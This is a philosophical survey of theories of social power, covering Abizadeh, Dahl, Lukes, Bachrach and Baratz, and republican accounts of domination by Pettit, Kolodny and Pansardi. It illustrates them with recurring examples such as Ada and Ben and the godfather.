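Abizadeh agrees with Dowding that power belongs to agents, and with Lukes that people can have power over others while doing nothing. To show how, he adds two tests to the welcome test, which an outcome passes if the agent favours it. An outcome passes the *intentional action test* if it comes about through something the agent intentionally does. It passes the *linkage test* if her favouring it helps to explain, in the right way, the intention with which she acts. When an agent exercises what Abizadeh calls *agential power*, the outcome passes all three tests.

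An outcome can pass the linkage test without the agent intending it, like the deference the film producer got on set. Abizadeh imagines a master in a comedy who always treats his slave well when he means to treat her badly, and badly when he means to treat her well. Once the master notices this, he can get what he wants by intending the opposite. The test also covers officials who do not care about results. A civil servant may want only to follow the correct procedure, but she favours her acts having their effect, so she exercises power over the people whose lives they change. This accounts for Lukes and Haglund's judge, whose personal wants play no part in the sentence given.

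*Elicitory power* is the power to *elicit* outcomes, which means getting them without intentionally doing anything to bring them about. The agent must still favour the outcome, and outcomes of that kind must vary with what she favours. If Ben stops singing because he knows that Ada likes quiet, and would start again if she came to like music, Ada elicits the quiet. Abizadeh calls this *structural power* when someone has it because of her place in a social structure.

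Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen act before he speaks. The simplest explanation is that they fear what he will do if they fail him. Abizadeh considers the objection that the godfather earned this reputation through his past deeds, so his power is active after all. He cites Dowding's *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003), a response to Barry, for this objection. Abizadeh answers that the godfather exercised power when he built his position but is not exercising it now. He then changes the example so that the men no longer fear the godfather. In one version, the godfather is a figurehead who can't punish anybody. His men serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because they need somebody's wishes to coordinate around. In another, the godfather is old and bedridden and has no rivals left, and his men serve him because they cannot imagine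 any other life.

Abizadeh's most politically important case is a capitalist who owns a giant corporation and wants only to maximise profit. If the government raised corporate taxes, he would move the business elsewhere, with terrible results for the local economy. The government knows this and keeps taxes low. The owner has not threatened anyone, and he need not have moved before, because the government knows how people in his position behave. Battegazzorre's requirement that B judge by A's own past actions would rule this case out, which is a reason to think the requirement is too strict.

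Dowding can say that the owner has power in reserve, since he could respond to a tax rise, but that the low taxes themselves are his luck. This distinction depends heavily on what the government happens to know. If a minister hasn't guessed the owner's plans and he telephones to tell her, he has used information to change her incentives and so has exercised social power. If she has already guessed them, he is lucky. Yet his position with respect to the government seems much the same in both cases.

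Abizadeh gives a further argument against calling such benefits luck. He imagines a society where people are disposed to notice and satisfy the wishes of those with light skin. A darker-skinned man buys a skin-lightening cream so that others will treat him as he wishes, and it works. He has exercised power, but only to imitate what light-skinned people already have without effort. It would be strange if he had power and they did not. Dowding could reply that a man who waters his garden brings something about, while his neighbour who gets rain is merely lucky. But rain does not fall because the neighbour wants it, whereas people in Abizadeh's society do respond to what light-skinned people want.

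The figurehead gets his men to do things that he can't bring about by acting, so if power-to requires action, the inclusion claim is false. If power-to is the capacity to *obtain* outcomes, as Abizadeh proposes, an outcome account still holds, because we find out how much power the figurehead has by asking which outcomes would follow from which wishes. But then "ability" no longer means quite what it does when we say someone is able to swim.

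Abizadeh also drops the requirement that the powerful person cause the outcome. In one of his examples, a farmer with a rainmaking machine resolves to use it if the day stays dry. It rains anyway. She did not cause the rain, but she ensured that it would rain, and Abizadeh counts this as effecting it. A more doubtful case is the owner of a small business who can't move because of family duties. He benefits because the government keeps taxes low for fear that hundreds of other small businesses will leave. Abizadeh counts this as power because the benefit would change with the owner's wishes. If small firms came to need educated workers, he and the others would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes to keep the firms that could leave. Abizadeh contrasts this with a neighbour who happens to splash water on your parched garden, and with an old water system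 that would go on supplying water even if you came to prefer kombucha.

But if only the immobile owner came to want higher taxes, he would not get them. Like Mexico in the comparison with Costa Rica, he gets his way because he wants what more influential people want. Abizadeh concedes part of the point, since he suspects that we should not resent or blame a person in the usual way if their power comes only from sharing other people's preferences.

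These disagreements arise from a difference over whose wishes to vary when we ask whether someone has power. Abizadeh varies the agent's own wishes and asks whether the outcomes follow them, while Barry and Dowding vary everyone else's and ask whether the agent still gets his way. The owner of the giant corporation counts as powerful by either method, because the government adapts to what he wants and he could leave if it stopped. The old godfather counts as powerful only by Abizadeh's. His men will do almost anything he wants, so someone who needs a favour from the gang would find him as useful to persuade as a godfather in his prime. But if his men tired of him, he could do nothing about it, so he would have no power in a quarrel with them.

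## Resistance and conflict as the mark of power over others

One tradition in social theory holds that social power is at bottom power over somebody, and that its mark is that one person prevails where another resists or has opposed interests. This tradition would judge the old godfather's power over his men by the quarrel he would lose with them, even though he gets almost everything he wants from them. The tradition runs from Weber through Dahl and his critics to Lukes's essay of 1974, and its members' ideas of resistance and conflict changed a good deal over that time.

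### Weber's test and Dahl's measure

Weber's phrase "in a position to" suggests that power requires only that someone would prevail if resisted. If "despite resistance" meant that someone must actually be resisting, a jailer would lose his power whenever the prisoner sat quietly. Merely getting what one wants does not meet this condition. Ada may wish Ben to stay in the yard, and he may stay, but we learn nothing about her power until we know what would happen if he tried to leave.

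Weber used another term, *Herrschaft*, usually translated as rule or authority, for power that people accept as legitimate. In *Opposition and dissidence*, Daase and Deitelhoff (2019) argue that this definition led to a lasting habit of studying rule through compliance. They think, however, that rule becomes visible mainly when rulers have to impose it on people who resist.

Dahl wanted a concept that political scientists could use in research, so he replaced will and resistance with probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A does w, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not do w. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to x and by means of w, is then

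M = p₁ − p₂.

Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. A polite request from his teacher does not change that chance, so the teacher has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request always makes the son go swimming instead, the father has what Dahl calls negative power.

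The formula does not require Jones to object, and he might even be grateful for the push. David Baldwin likewise argues in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) that Dahl's concept implies nothing about B's preferences and does not require compulsion.

Dahl brought conflict into his work on power when he studied New Haven. In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had argued that small elites held power, Mills in the whole country and Hunter in a city of half a million people. According to Lukes's *Power* (2005), Dahl objected that neither had tested the claim against specific decisions. To confirm it, a researcher would have to take a fair sample of important decisions on which the supposed elite wanted something that other groups opposed, and find that the elite regularly won. Dahl chose decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and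 counted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city.

Dahl's colleague Nelson Polsby defended the focus on disputes by arguing that direct conflict comes closest to an experimental test of people's capacity to affect outcomes. These writers used conflict to measure power, but their definitions of power did not require it. In his rough test of influence in New Haven, Dahl even gave people credit for initiating a policy that nobody opposed.

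The phrase "would not otherwise do" raises a separate difficulty when more people act than the outcome requires. Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim tied up in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, so the victim would still have died if one had stayed at home. No single assassin made the difference, although each helped to kill him. Lukes described a similar case in 1974, in which two people each do enough to change B's course. He held that both exercise power, even though neither makes a difference to the result.

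### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in the 1960s that Dahl's method could make a closed political system look open. Suppose Ada and Ben hold a weekly meeting to settle household questions, and Ada writes the agenda but never lists the gate. The minutes may show Ben winning as often as Ada on meals and the colour of the curtains, and a researcher who counts victories will conclude that they share power equally.

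Bachrach and Baratz adopted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the mobilization of bias. They used *nondecision* for a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision may stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it from reaching the people who could grant it, or defeat it during implementation. In their study of Baltimore, the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces on poverty to keep black residents' demands from becoming politically threatening.

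Defenders of Dahl replied that nobody can study what does not happen, since every event has infinitely many alternatives. Bachrach and Baratz partly conceded this and required the researcher to find a grievance, though it could be one that had never entered politics. If there was none, the researcher had to presume that people agreed with the existing arrangements. Bachrach and Baratz added that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse whether this agreement was genuine.

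Lukes argued that the most effective use of power prevents conflict from arising, by shaping what people want or leaving them unable to imagine anything different. A researcher who looks only for grievances will mistake their absence for consent. Lukes therefore located the conflict in people's interests, so his 1974 definition requires A to harm B's interests but does not require B to complain. The conflict can be *latent*, meaning that the interests of the powerful clash with the real interests of others, who may not know what those are.

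Lukes also explained why earlier writers had thought that power required open conflict. Saying that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. When A and B want different things and A wins, we already know what B would have done. Without an open dispute, we have to find that out some other way. Lukes's model for doing this was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution, which compared Gary with East Chicago. The two cities were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. Crenson argued that Gary was slower because US Steel dominated the city, which also had a strong party organisation, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies.

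Comparing similar towns is a sensible way to find out what people in one of them would have done without a dominant company. But the comparison is weaker evidence than open conflict, because the towns also differed in party organisation, and Dowding explains the same delay as a collective action problem.

Polsby's more basic objection to the idea of real interests was that if a class disagrees with the researcher about what is good for it, the researcher can always attribute the disagreement to false consciousness, so no evidence could refute the theory. Lukes answered that B, not A or the researcher, identifies B's real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, independently of A's power. This makes the claim testable in principle, but in practice the people whose judgment we need are often still living under the power in question.

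### The conflict that power-to was said to hide

Lukes gave this definition partly in opposition to Hannah Arendt and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Arendt understood power as the human ability to act in concert. Parsons understood it as a capacity to make members of a collective organisation perform obligations that its collective goals make legitimate. He said that threatening people without such justification should not be called power.

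Lukes objected mainly that these definitions attend to "power to" and ignore "power over". They treat power as an ability or facility, and so leave out "the conflictual aspect of power", the fact that people exercise it over others. In his view this removes the reason for studying power, which is to learn how some people secure the compliance of others by overcoming or averting their opposition. He added that his own vocabulary could express everything Parsons and Arendt wanted to say. He would call it influence when people affect each other significantly without a conflict of interests, and keep the word "power" for cases where their interests conflict.

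The complaint is justified against Parsons. His definition requires legitimate collective goals, so it leaves out the tyrant who rules by threats alone. Morriss's concept of power-to has no such requirement and includes the tyrant's ability to have people shot. Lukes himself withdrew the complaint when he revised his view in 2005.

A weaker version of the complaint still holds. A list of what a mayor can accomplish might include balancing the budget but omit closing a clinic, which she would do to balance it. That list would be incomplete, since she can bring about both outcomes. But people who study power through abilities must choose which outcomes to list, and they can easily list only the goals of the powerful. Lukes's worry is therefore a reason to doubt that the replacement claim would work in practice, but it does not count against the inclusion claim.

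### Four places in a formula

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh argues that theorists mistakenly equate social power with power-over because they assume, with Weber, that social power always presupposes a capacity to overcome resistance. He rejects this assumption because the ability to get things done with the help of others is just as social. He also distinguishes power over a person from what he calls *power-despite-resistance*.

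In Field's example of the race for an apple, the faster runner gets it despite everything the slower one does to prevent it. He has power despite her resistance, but it would be odd to say he has power over her, since he cannot make her run, stop or do anything else. Someone can also have power over people who never resist, as the godfather clearly does over his frightened henchmen.

Abizadeh's own definition of social power gives resistance one place among four. In symbols, an agent v in a structural context c has social power to the extent that

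v can effect outcomes O, with the assistance of agents X, despite the resistance of agents Y.

Suppose v is Ada, and O is Ben staying in the yard until evening. The context c includes the wall, the lock and the law that makes the house hers. X contains her brother, who watches the gate while she has lunch, and Y contains Ben. If the brother changes sides, he moves from X to Y, and Ada may no longer be able to keep Ben in. If she instead wants the yard swept and Ben sweeps it, Ben belongs in X.

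But Ben may be sweeping only because he is afraid of Ada, in which case she has power over one of her own assistants. Abizadeh allows for this, since he holds that power over people and power with them are compatible and that each can be the basis of the other. So we cannot tell whom Ada has power over just from who is in X and who is in Y. The formula describes an ability to bring about outcomes, with resistance as one of the conditions under which the agent can do so. It therefore supports the inclusion claim but does not help with demarcation.

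Kolodny objected that this makes all agential power social, since X and Y may both be empty. Abizadeh could reply that c has to be a social context, which the castaway's island is not. This would exclude the castaway, but not a woman who lifts a boulder in her own garden, since she lives in a society. Abizadeh might welcome this result, because he thinks her ability depends partly on her neighbours leaving her alone. But then almost everything anyone can do outside a desert island is social power, and the term distinguishes very little.

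Kolodny would replace "despite the resistance of agents Y" with "thereby affecting patients Y", which removes overcoming resistance from the definition. Suppose a council can close a bus route. A few passengers protest, most grumble at home, and some have not heard about it. Abizadeh's Y contains the protesters, whereas Kolodny's contains every passenger who would lose the bus, including a child too young to object. Kolodny's definition therefore better identifies who is subject to the council's power.

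Kolodny's definition uses the word "affect", but it avoids the trouble that word caused with the man who took out his wallet. The agent must still be able to effect O, and the patients are the people she affects in doing so. The almsgiver effected nothing by being robbed, so he gains no power over the thief. A new difficulty arises because an agent's acts may affect many people. A woman who builds a house affects the neighbour who loses his view, the shop that sells her the bricks and perhaps the next buyer on the street. They are all patients of her social power, but we would not usually say that she has power over all of them. This does not count against Kolodny's definition, because he is defining social power, which is the wider notion. But like Abizadeh's formula, his definition leaves the boundaries of power-over unsettled.

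### Four cases

Ben admires Ada so much that he does whatever she suggests. He never resists, and if he did, she would have no means of overcoming it, so she fails Weber's test even on the looser reading. On Dahl's measure she has great power, because her suggestions make a large difference to what Ben does. Bachrach and Baratz would call this authority if Ben obeys because her requests seem reasonable in terms of his own values. Lukes in 1974 would have called it influence, as long as nothing she asked for went against Ben's interests.

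This last answer makes Ada's power depend on what she happens to ask. If she could get Ben to sign away his house by mentioning that she would like it, she has that ability even on days when she only asks him to fetch a chair. His willingness gives her considerable power over him. If power over others required resistance, then by definition no one could have power over a devoted follower.

*A benevolent guardian.* Ada is now the guardian of Ben, a small child, and puts him to bed at eight. He screams and kicks, but he goes to bed. Weber and Dahl would both clearly count this as power. But bedtime is good for Ben, so it is hard to see how Ada exercises power over him on Lukes's 1974 definition. Lukes considered two ways to deal with this type of case. On the first, A has short-term power over B, which ends when B recognises his real interests. On the second, B has a real interest in his own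 autonomy, so overriding his objections always goes against his interests. Lukes found the second attractive but was inclined towards the first, although he saw that tyrants could abuse it.

Neither fits a child very well. Ben may not recognise for years that his bedtime was good for him, and Ada's power over him does not end once he stops screaming about it. Abizadeh's view that people may welcome power-over, or benefit from it, seems more natural here. On that view, we can know that a guardian has power over a child without settling whether that power is bad for the child.

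Ada locks the gate every morning, and Ben, who likes to read in the yard, never goes near it. He has no grievance and offers no resistance. By Dahl's measure, if Ben would have stayed in anyway, the lock gives Ada zero power over his staying in. If he would have gone out on two days in a hundred, it gives her 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, whereas the teacher's power over Jones was 0.98. But on those two days alone, M is 1, though the lock is the same every day. Dahl's measure here is the same as Barry's decisiveness, which falls when people are already inclined to do what the agent wants.

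Lukes's 1974 account does no better if Ben would have read all day anyway, because it too requires that he would have thought or acted differently without the lock. On this account, Ada has power over Ben only if the lock explains his habits, for example because he took up reading after years of being unable to leave. The looser reading of Weber gives the most plausible answer. If Ben tried the gate, Ada would prevail, so she has the power to keep him in. Abizadeh's formula can give the same answer if Y includes Ben as someone whose resistance Ada could overcome. On Kolodny's version, the answer depends on whether losing an option that Ben does not want affects him.

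Ada threatens to burn Ben's letters if he leaves. He leaves anyway, and she burns them. Ben has resisted, and Ada has not carried out her will. Bachrach and Baratz would not call this coercion, since for them coercion secures compliance. In Dahl's terms, one failure does not show that her threats have no effect, because Ben could still leave sometimes even if M, Dahl's measure of power, were 0.6. If the threat made him angry enough to go when he would otherwise have stayed, M would be negative.

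Lukes distinguishes exercising power from exercising it successfully, which secures the other person's compliance. On his definition, Ada exercises power over Ben when she burns the letters, because she harms his interests and makes him feel what he would not otherwise have felt. It is simpler to name the outcomes one by one. Ada could not keep Ben in by threatening him, but she could destroy his letters. The second ability gives her some power over him even though he defied her. An account of power-to handles this case better than asking in general whether she has power over him.

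### What resistance is evidence of

These cases count against treating resistance, whether actual or merely possible, as a mark of power-over, but resistance is still useful for comparing powers. If Ada can keep Ben in the yard only while he doesn't mind, her hold on him is weaker than if she could do it against his will, and weaker still than if she could do it with her brother and the neighbours on Ben's side. The Y in Abizadeh's formula records how much opposition her ability can withstand, while Kolodny's Y records whom it affects. A theorist can use both, and will need both to describe how firmly a government holds power and who lives under it.

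Open resistance is also good evidence of what people would otherwise have done, as Polsby and Lukes both saw, but its absence is hard to interpret. A town without open conflict may have a government that nobody minds or one that nobody dares to oppose. Lukes pointed out that politicians may decline to raise a proposal because they know a powerful group would reject it. People also tend not to start fights they expect to lose. The disputes a researcher can observe are therefore likely to be those that both sides thought they could win, so counting wins and losses will tend to understate the power of anyone whom others have given up challenging.

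## The case that domination is a phenomenon of its own

People who have given up challenging a powerful person may live for years without that person doing anything to them. Several philosophers think these people suffer something that a list of abilities would leave out, and call it domination. The word comes from the Latin *dominatio*, the relation that made a slave dependent on the will of a master, or *dominus*.

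### Pitkin's two meanings

Hanna Pitkin based the distinction on language. In *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972), she traced the word "power" to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean to be able, and concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But she thought "power over" means something different from "power to". A person may have power to do something alone, whereas power over someone requires at least two people.

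This difference in meaning does not show that power over a person is anything other than an ability. Being able to waltz is as much an ability as being able to whistle, even though waltzing takes two people. To go further than Pitkin, one has to find a feature of power over people that a full description of the ability would leave out. Later writers suggest four such features. Power over people can exist when nobody uses it, and it depends on people other than the two involved, on how the two people's positions compare, and on whether anything checks the stronger party.

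### Interference at will

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop the point about checks. He and Frank Lovett defend republicanism, the view that people are free when no one has mastery over them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. To interfere is to remove one of the person's options, replace it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these.

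Ada interferes with Ben when she locks the gate, when she threatens to burn his letters if he leaves, and when she lies that the wall is about to fall. She does not interfere when she truthfully warns him about the wall. Pettit's definition therefore excludes honest advice, which Dowding's social power and Gilabert's broad definition both include.

Republicans call a power of this kind arbitrary, which critics have often taken as a moral judgment. Pettit replies that "arbitrary" describes the power and means roughly "unchecked". A slave owner who always decides wisely still has arbitrary power, because only his own will determines what he does.

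On this view, any unchecked power over a choice is somewhat bad, but it amounts to domination of the *person* only when it is over what Pettit calls the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others or moving house. People have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

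### Mill's promise

John Stuart Mill's marriage is a clear example of someone having power without using it. When he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a protest against the powers that the law gave to husbands and promised never to use them. The law would have backed him if he had broken the promise, so a republican would say that his wife lived as she chose by his permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a man who rejects the patriarchy of his society but whose testimony in court still counts for more than a woman's.

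On Abizadeh's reading, Mill's power was an ability that he declined to use, so an account of abilities would include it. Pettit similarly takes domination to lie in an actual feature of the stronger party, a power to interfere that he would use if his will turned hostile.

Pettit makes a further distinction in reply to Niko Kolodny, who accuses republicans of complaining about mere possibilities. It may be possible *for* someone to interfere with you, or only possible *that* someone will come to have that power. Ada dominates Ben because she can lock the gate now, but a stranger who might one day buy the house does not dominate him. Pettit adds that the stronger party has to know about the power. If Ada has a key in her coat but doesn't know that it fits the gate, she cannot lock Ben in at will. The weaker party need not know, since someone who discovers years later that another person could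 have interfered with his basic liberties will realise that he was less free than he thought.

Domination by groups is harder to judge. Kolodny argues that if everyone else joined together to encroach on you, they would succeed, so republicans have to say that everybody is always dominated. Pettit denies this. In his example, you walk into a café where the customers are hostile racists. They dominate you as a group only if each knows that the others would back him if he told you to get out. Otherwise, they could become a dominating group but are not yet one. This dispute is about when people have an ability jointly, which is also a question for anyone who studies power-to.

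### The teacher's grade

In *The Forms of Power* (1990), Thomas Wartenberg considered a teacher who grades a student. The grade gives the teacher power over the student because universities and employers will act on it. Wartenberg called these third parties *peripheral agents*. He concluded that we can't understand the teacher's power by looking at the teacher and the student alone.

Morriss's answer about interdependence works here too, if we count the peripheral agents among the conditions of the teacher's ability. The teacher can write a failing mark whatever anyone else thinks, but she can keep the student out of medical school only as long as admissions officers read the mark and care about it. If they stop, she can no longer keep the student out, and Wartenberg would expect her power to disappear at the same point.

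His account does draw attention to the part other people play in the teacher's power, which is easy to overlook. Like Mill, the teacher cannot get rid of her power by being kind, since the admissions officers will go on treating her marks as they do. The officers could end her power over the student, perhaps without ever having thought about him. A list of everyone's abilities would include this one, but a researcher who asked only what the teacher could do would miss it.

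Wartenberg also held that one person dominates another only because the first belongs to a dominant group and the second to a subordinate one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a minority position. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who holds a related view, argues that a mugger who catches you alone does not dominate you, because his power does not express a difference in status. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates you for as long as he has you in his power. Gädeke and Pettit can agree about everything the mugger is able to do, so an account of his abilities will not settle which of them is right.

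Feminist theorists have also described women whom peripheral agents keep in a weak position even though no particular man has power over them. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, his replies to critics, Kolodny (2025) objects that it is hard to make sense of domination without someone or something that dominates. He prefers the comparative claim that such women have less power than men.

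### Being set beneath someone

In his reply to Abizadeh, Kolodny had already listed a power's outcome and the people it affects as separate items. His account of social hierarchy gives those people a complaint of their own. In *The Pecking Order*, a summary of his 2023 book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) argues that there is a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person.

Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, explains how Kolodny argues that domination is a phenomenon of its own. Kolodny takes widely held beliefs about politics and asks whether two simpler kinds of complaint could explain them, namely that other people have failed to improve our situation when they owed it to us, or that they have invaded our bodies or property. If a state gave everybody what they were owed and used force only in justified defence, neither complaint would apply, but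 many people would still think that the state had to justify its position over them. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, calls what remains a "stubborn residue" and explains it by a claim that each of us has against standing in a relation of inferiority to another individual.

On this account, inferiority can come from another person's greater power, authority or regard (favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy). You may be someone's inferior because he has more power over third parties than you have, even if he has no power over you. Kolodny imagines a society without cabs where drivers sometimes stop for hitchhikers. Many drivers give lifts to white people, but none to black people. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choices, but white people clearly have more power here.

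The reductive view can easily explain comparisons like this one. If we know what each hitchhiker can obtain by standing at the roadside, we know which has more power, just as we know which of two people is taller if we know their heights. That one hitchhiker is more powerful than the other is not a further fact, although a researcher who looked at only one of them would miss it.

In a more difficult case of Kolodny's, the announced punishment for assaulting a white person is harsher and more condemnatory than the one for assaulting a black person, though the two deter equally well. The difference gives white people no more power than black people, but the law still treats them as having a higher status. Kolodny classes this as a difference in regard, not in power, so the case doesn't refute the claim that power over others is a kind of ability. It does, however, show that people can have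 equal abilities and unequal standing.

Kolodny's theory also gives a different answer about Mill. As Pettit reads it, greater power produces subordination only if the stronger person exercises or endorses it, or the weaker person submits to it. Mill refused to use his legal power over his wife and condemned it in writing. If she did not defer to it either, then on this theory that power did not make her his subordinate, although on Pettit's view he still dominated her. Whether she was subordinate, on this theory, depends partly on attitudes, which a list of what each of them could do would leave out.

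### Two employers

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government but lets her speak freely at election time. We can compare two employers to see whether a check is more than a limit on ability. Hill and Lane each own a printing works. They have the same wishes, and neither has ever wanted to dismiss anyone over politics. Hill can dismiss anyone for any reason, but Lane's workers can appeal to a tribunal that reinstates people dismissed for their opinions. After thirty years, nobody at either works has lost a job for speaking, so their records are the same.

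If Hill wanted to get rid of an outspoken printer, the printer would go, but if Lane wanted to, the printer would soon be back at work. The tribunal also weakens Lane's threats. Suppose that a job is worth 100 to a printer and speaking his mind is worth 20. At Hill's works, he will keep quiet if he thinks there is more than one chance in five that he will lose his job for speaking. If the tribunal wrongly upholds one dismissal in ten, then at Lane's works he will speak even if he is certain to be dismissed, because his expected loss is only 10, leaving aside the trouble of appealing.

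This supports the reductive view. "At will" describes a pattern in what Hill can bring about, since he can have a printer dismissed whatever the printer has done. Lane can have a printer dismissed for stealing paper, but not for merely annoying her. We can describe this difference without mentioning rights, which we could not do when Ada was either a warden or someone who had found the key in the street. Because Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, we can explain his idea of an unchecked power over a choice quite well in terms of abilities. We can do this less completely for domination of a person, since we need a view about how people live well to decide which choices are basic liberties.

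But we have to consider more people than the employer. Suppose there is no tribunal, but Lane's father owns the building and forbids any dismissal he dislikes. If he happens to dislike the same dismissals that the tribunal would overturn, Lane is no more able to get rid of her printers than she was under the tribunal. But the printers now keep their jobs only as long as the father is willing to protect them, so he has the unchecked power that she lacks. To describe the difference, we need to know what both the father and the printers can do. The printers can make a tribunal hear their case, but they can only hope that the father will protect them.

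Pettit allows that social norms, like laws, can check a power. Hill may hold back because his neighbours would shun him if he dismissed a man for his politics. It is less clear that this takes away an ability, since Hill could still dismiss the printer and put up with the neighbours. A defender of the reductive view can say that Hill cannot both dismiss the printer and keep his friends. This is true, but we then need to know how bad the consequences must be for Hill before his power counts as checked.

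### When both have the same power

Two people can also have unchecked power over each other. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines a Wild West where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first is almost certain to kill, and where no one avenges or prosecutes a killing. Everyone has the power to kill anyone else with impunity, but nobody has more power than anyone else.

Equal power often works as a check. If Ada and Ben hold each other's letters, neither can burn the other's without losing their own. In Schmidt's case the victim cannot retaliate, so equal power doesn't check anyone.

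Schmidt thinks that the people in his Wild West dominate one another. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that they do not, because if they did, we would have to give up much of what theorists say about domination. We could no longer call it a form of mastery or subjugation, say that it denies people equal status, or use it to identify what is wrong in cases like that of the kindly slave master. It would also be harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable, at least at first sight.

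MacRae and Schmidt can agree about who is able to shoot whom and still define domination differently. We can state both definitions in terms of abilities, though only one requires that the abilities be unequal. We can apply either definition once we know who can bring about what, but that knowledge is not enough to choose between them. MacRae chooses by asking what is wrong with being a slave or a subject wife, so his disagreement with Schmidt is partly about morality.

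### Pansardi's account without a moral test

Pamela Pansardi thinks we can define domination without first deciding what is wrong with it. Pansardi's *A non-normative theory of power and domination* (2013) presents domination as an extreme inequality in the social distribution of power. *Democracy, domination and the distribution of power* (Pansardi 2016) develops this idea using Mario Stoppino's account of power as an exchange of resources. These resources can be means of violence, economic goods, or symbolic goods such as prestige. They include personal abilities, so someone with far greater skill could dominate others who needed what only that skill could provide.

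If two people value each other's resources equally, they have reciprocal power. If one holds everything that matters to the other, who has nothing to offer in return, the first dominates the second. Most relationships fall somewhere between, so domination differs from other power only in degree. Pansardi does not require the stronger person to harm the weaker for domination to exist. A law that makes companies pollute less may well reduce their shareholders' profits, but it would be odd to call this domination. She leaves the question of when domination is bad to a separate moral theory.

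This is the most helpful account of domination for a defender of the reductive view, because it makes domination an extreme case of a power that people have to varying degrees. Pansardi also thinks it explains the three conditions in Lovett's definition, which are dependence, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness. Someone who depends on another person for something essential that nobody else can provide has little chance of leaving, so the other can interfere at will, much as a monopolist can set prices.

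This last step is doubtful. If a regulator sets the prices of a town's only water company, the customers depend on the company completely, but it can't charge them what it likes. Similarly, Hill and Lane may pay the same wages to equally desperate printers, and yet only Hill can dismiss them at will. Pansardi could answer that the regulator and the tribunal are resources of the weaker party. But then a person's resources include the ability to get others to act for him, and we are again comparing abilities.

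### The wrong of being subject

Pettit thinks that someone under another's power has two reasons for concern. One is that the other person may interfere, which matters more the more likely it is. The other is being under that person's power at all, which remains a reason for concern however unlikely interference is. If the chance of Mill's ever using his legal power over his wife was one in a million, the expected harm to her was tiny, but Pettit would say that she had nearly as good a reason as any other wife to object to her position.

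A defender of the reductive view might deny that there is a second concern and say that being subject to someone is bad because of the risk, the fear, and the effort people put into staying in favour. This explains much of what is wrong with most masters and many employers. But it implies that someone has nothing to complain of when he learns that he spent years at the mercy of a man who would never have harmed him, and many people would disagree.

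The alternative is to accept that there is a separate wrong but hold that it rests entirely on facts about ability. A list of facts can't explain by itself why something is wrong, just as a list of killings can't explain why murder is wrong. So the failure of facts about ability to explain the wrong does not show that the power is more than an ability. This seems to me the better answer, at least to Pettit, whose second concern is about a power that the stronger party actually has. But it means giving up the full replacement claim, because the reason to object to such a power is part of what matters about it.

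Kolodny would not accept that the wrong rests on abilities alone. He regards the republican complaint as an unstable mixture of a wish for protection from invasion and an objection to hierarchy. His own view depends on other facts about the people involved. On his view, an inequality of power is less objectionable if the two people also stand as equals in some other recognised relationship. Hill's power over one of his printers might be less objectionable if they were also equal partners in something else, even if Hill could dismiss him as easily as any other printer. That equality may consist partly of abilities, such as having an equal vote, but it also consists of how they regard each other.

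Kolodny and Pettit both appeal to slavery and caste, where people suffer unchecked power and inferior rank together, so these examples do not show which of the two makes the relation wrong. Unchecked power can exist without inferior rank when the stronger party is an organisation. Suppose Hill sells his works to a company that can dismiss the printers just as freely. Pettit thinks a company can dominate people as an individual can, so on his view the printers are no better off. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, so he would have to ask whether the printers are now inferior to any of the individuals who run the company.

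## Power with others and feminist accounts of power as capacity

Each of Hill's printers depends on him, but he also depends on them. He can replace one printer who stops work, but if they all stop he has nothing to sell. Some theorists think that if we start the study of power from domination, we will describe the printers' position well but overlook what they can do about it. These theorists would rather start from what people can do, especially together.

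### Follett and Arendt

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management and politics, gave this idea its name in the 1920s. In her 1925 lecture *Power*, she contrasted power-over, which one person or group has over another, with *power-with*, which people develop jointly. She understood power in general as the ability to make things happen, so her starting point was close to Morriss's. She thought that managers and workers could often both get what they wanted if they found out each side's real aims. Her best-known example is a disagreement in a library, where another reader wanted a window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, which gave the other reader fresh air and kept the wind off Follett. She admitted that this does not always work, for instance when two men want to marry the same woman.

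The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reserved the word "power" for joint action. In 1970 she defined it as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, a gunman who makes a crowd lie down uses violence, which depends on weapons, rather than power, which depends on numbers. The crowd would have power if its members acted together to disarm him. Arendt also regarded power as an end in itself and as inherently legitimate.

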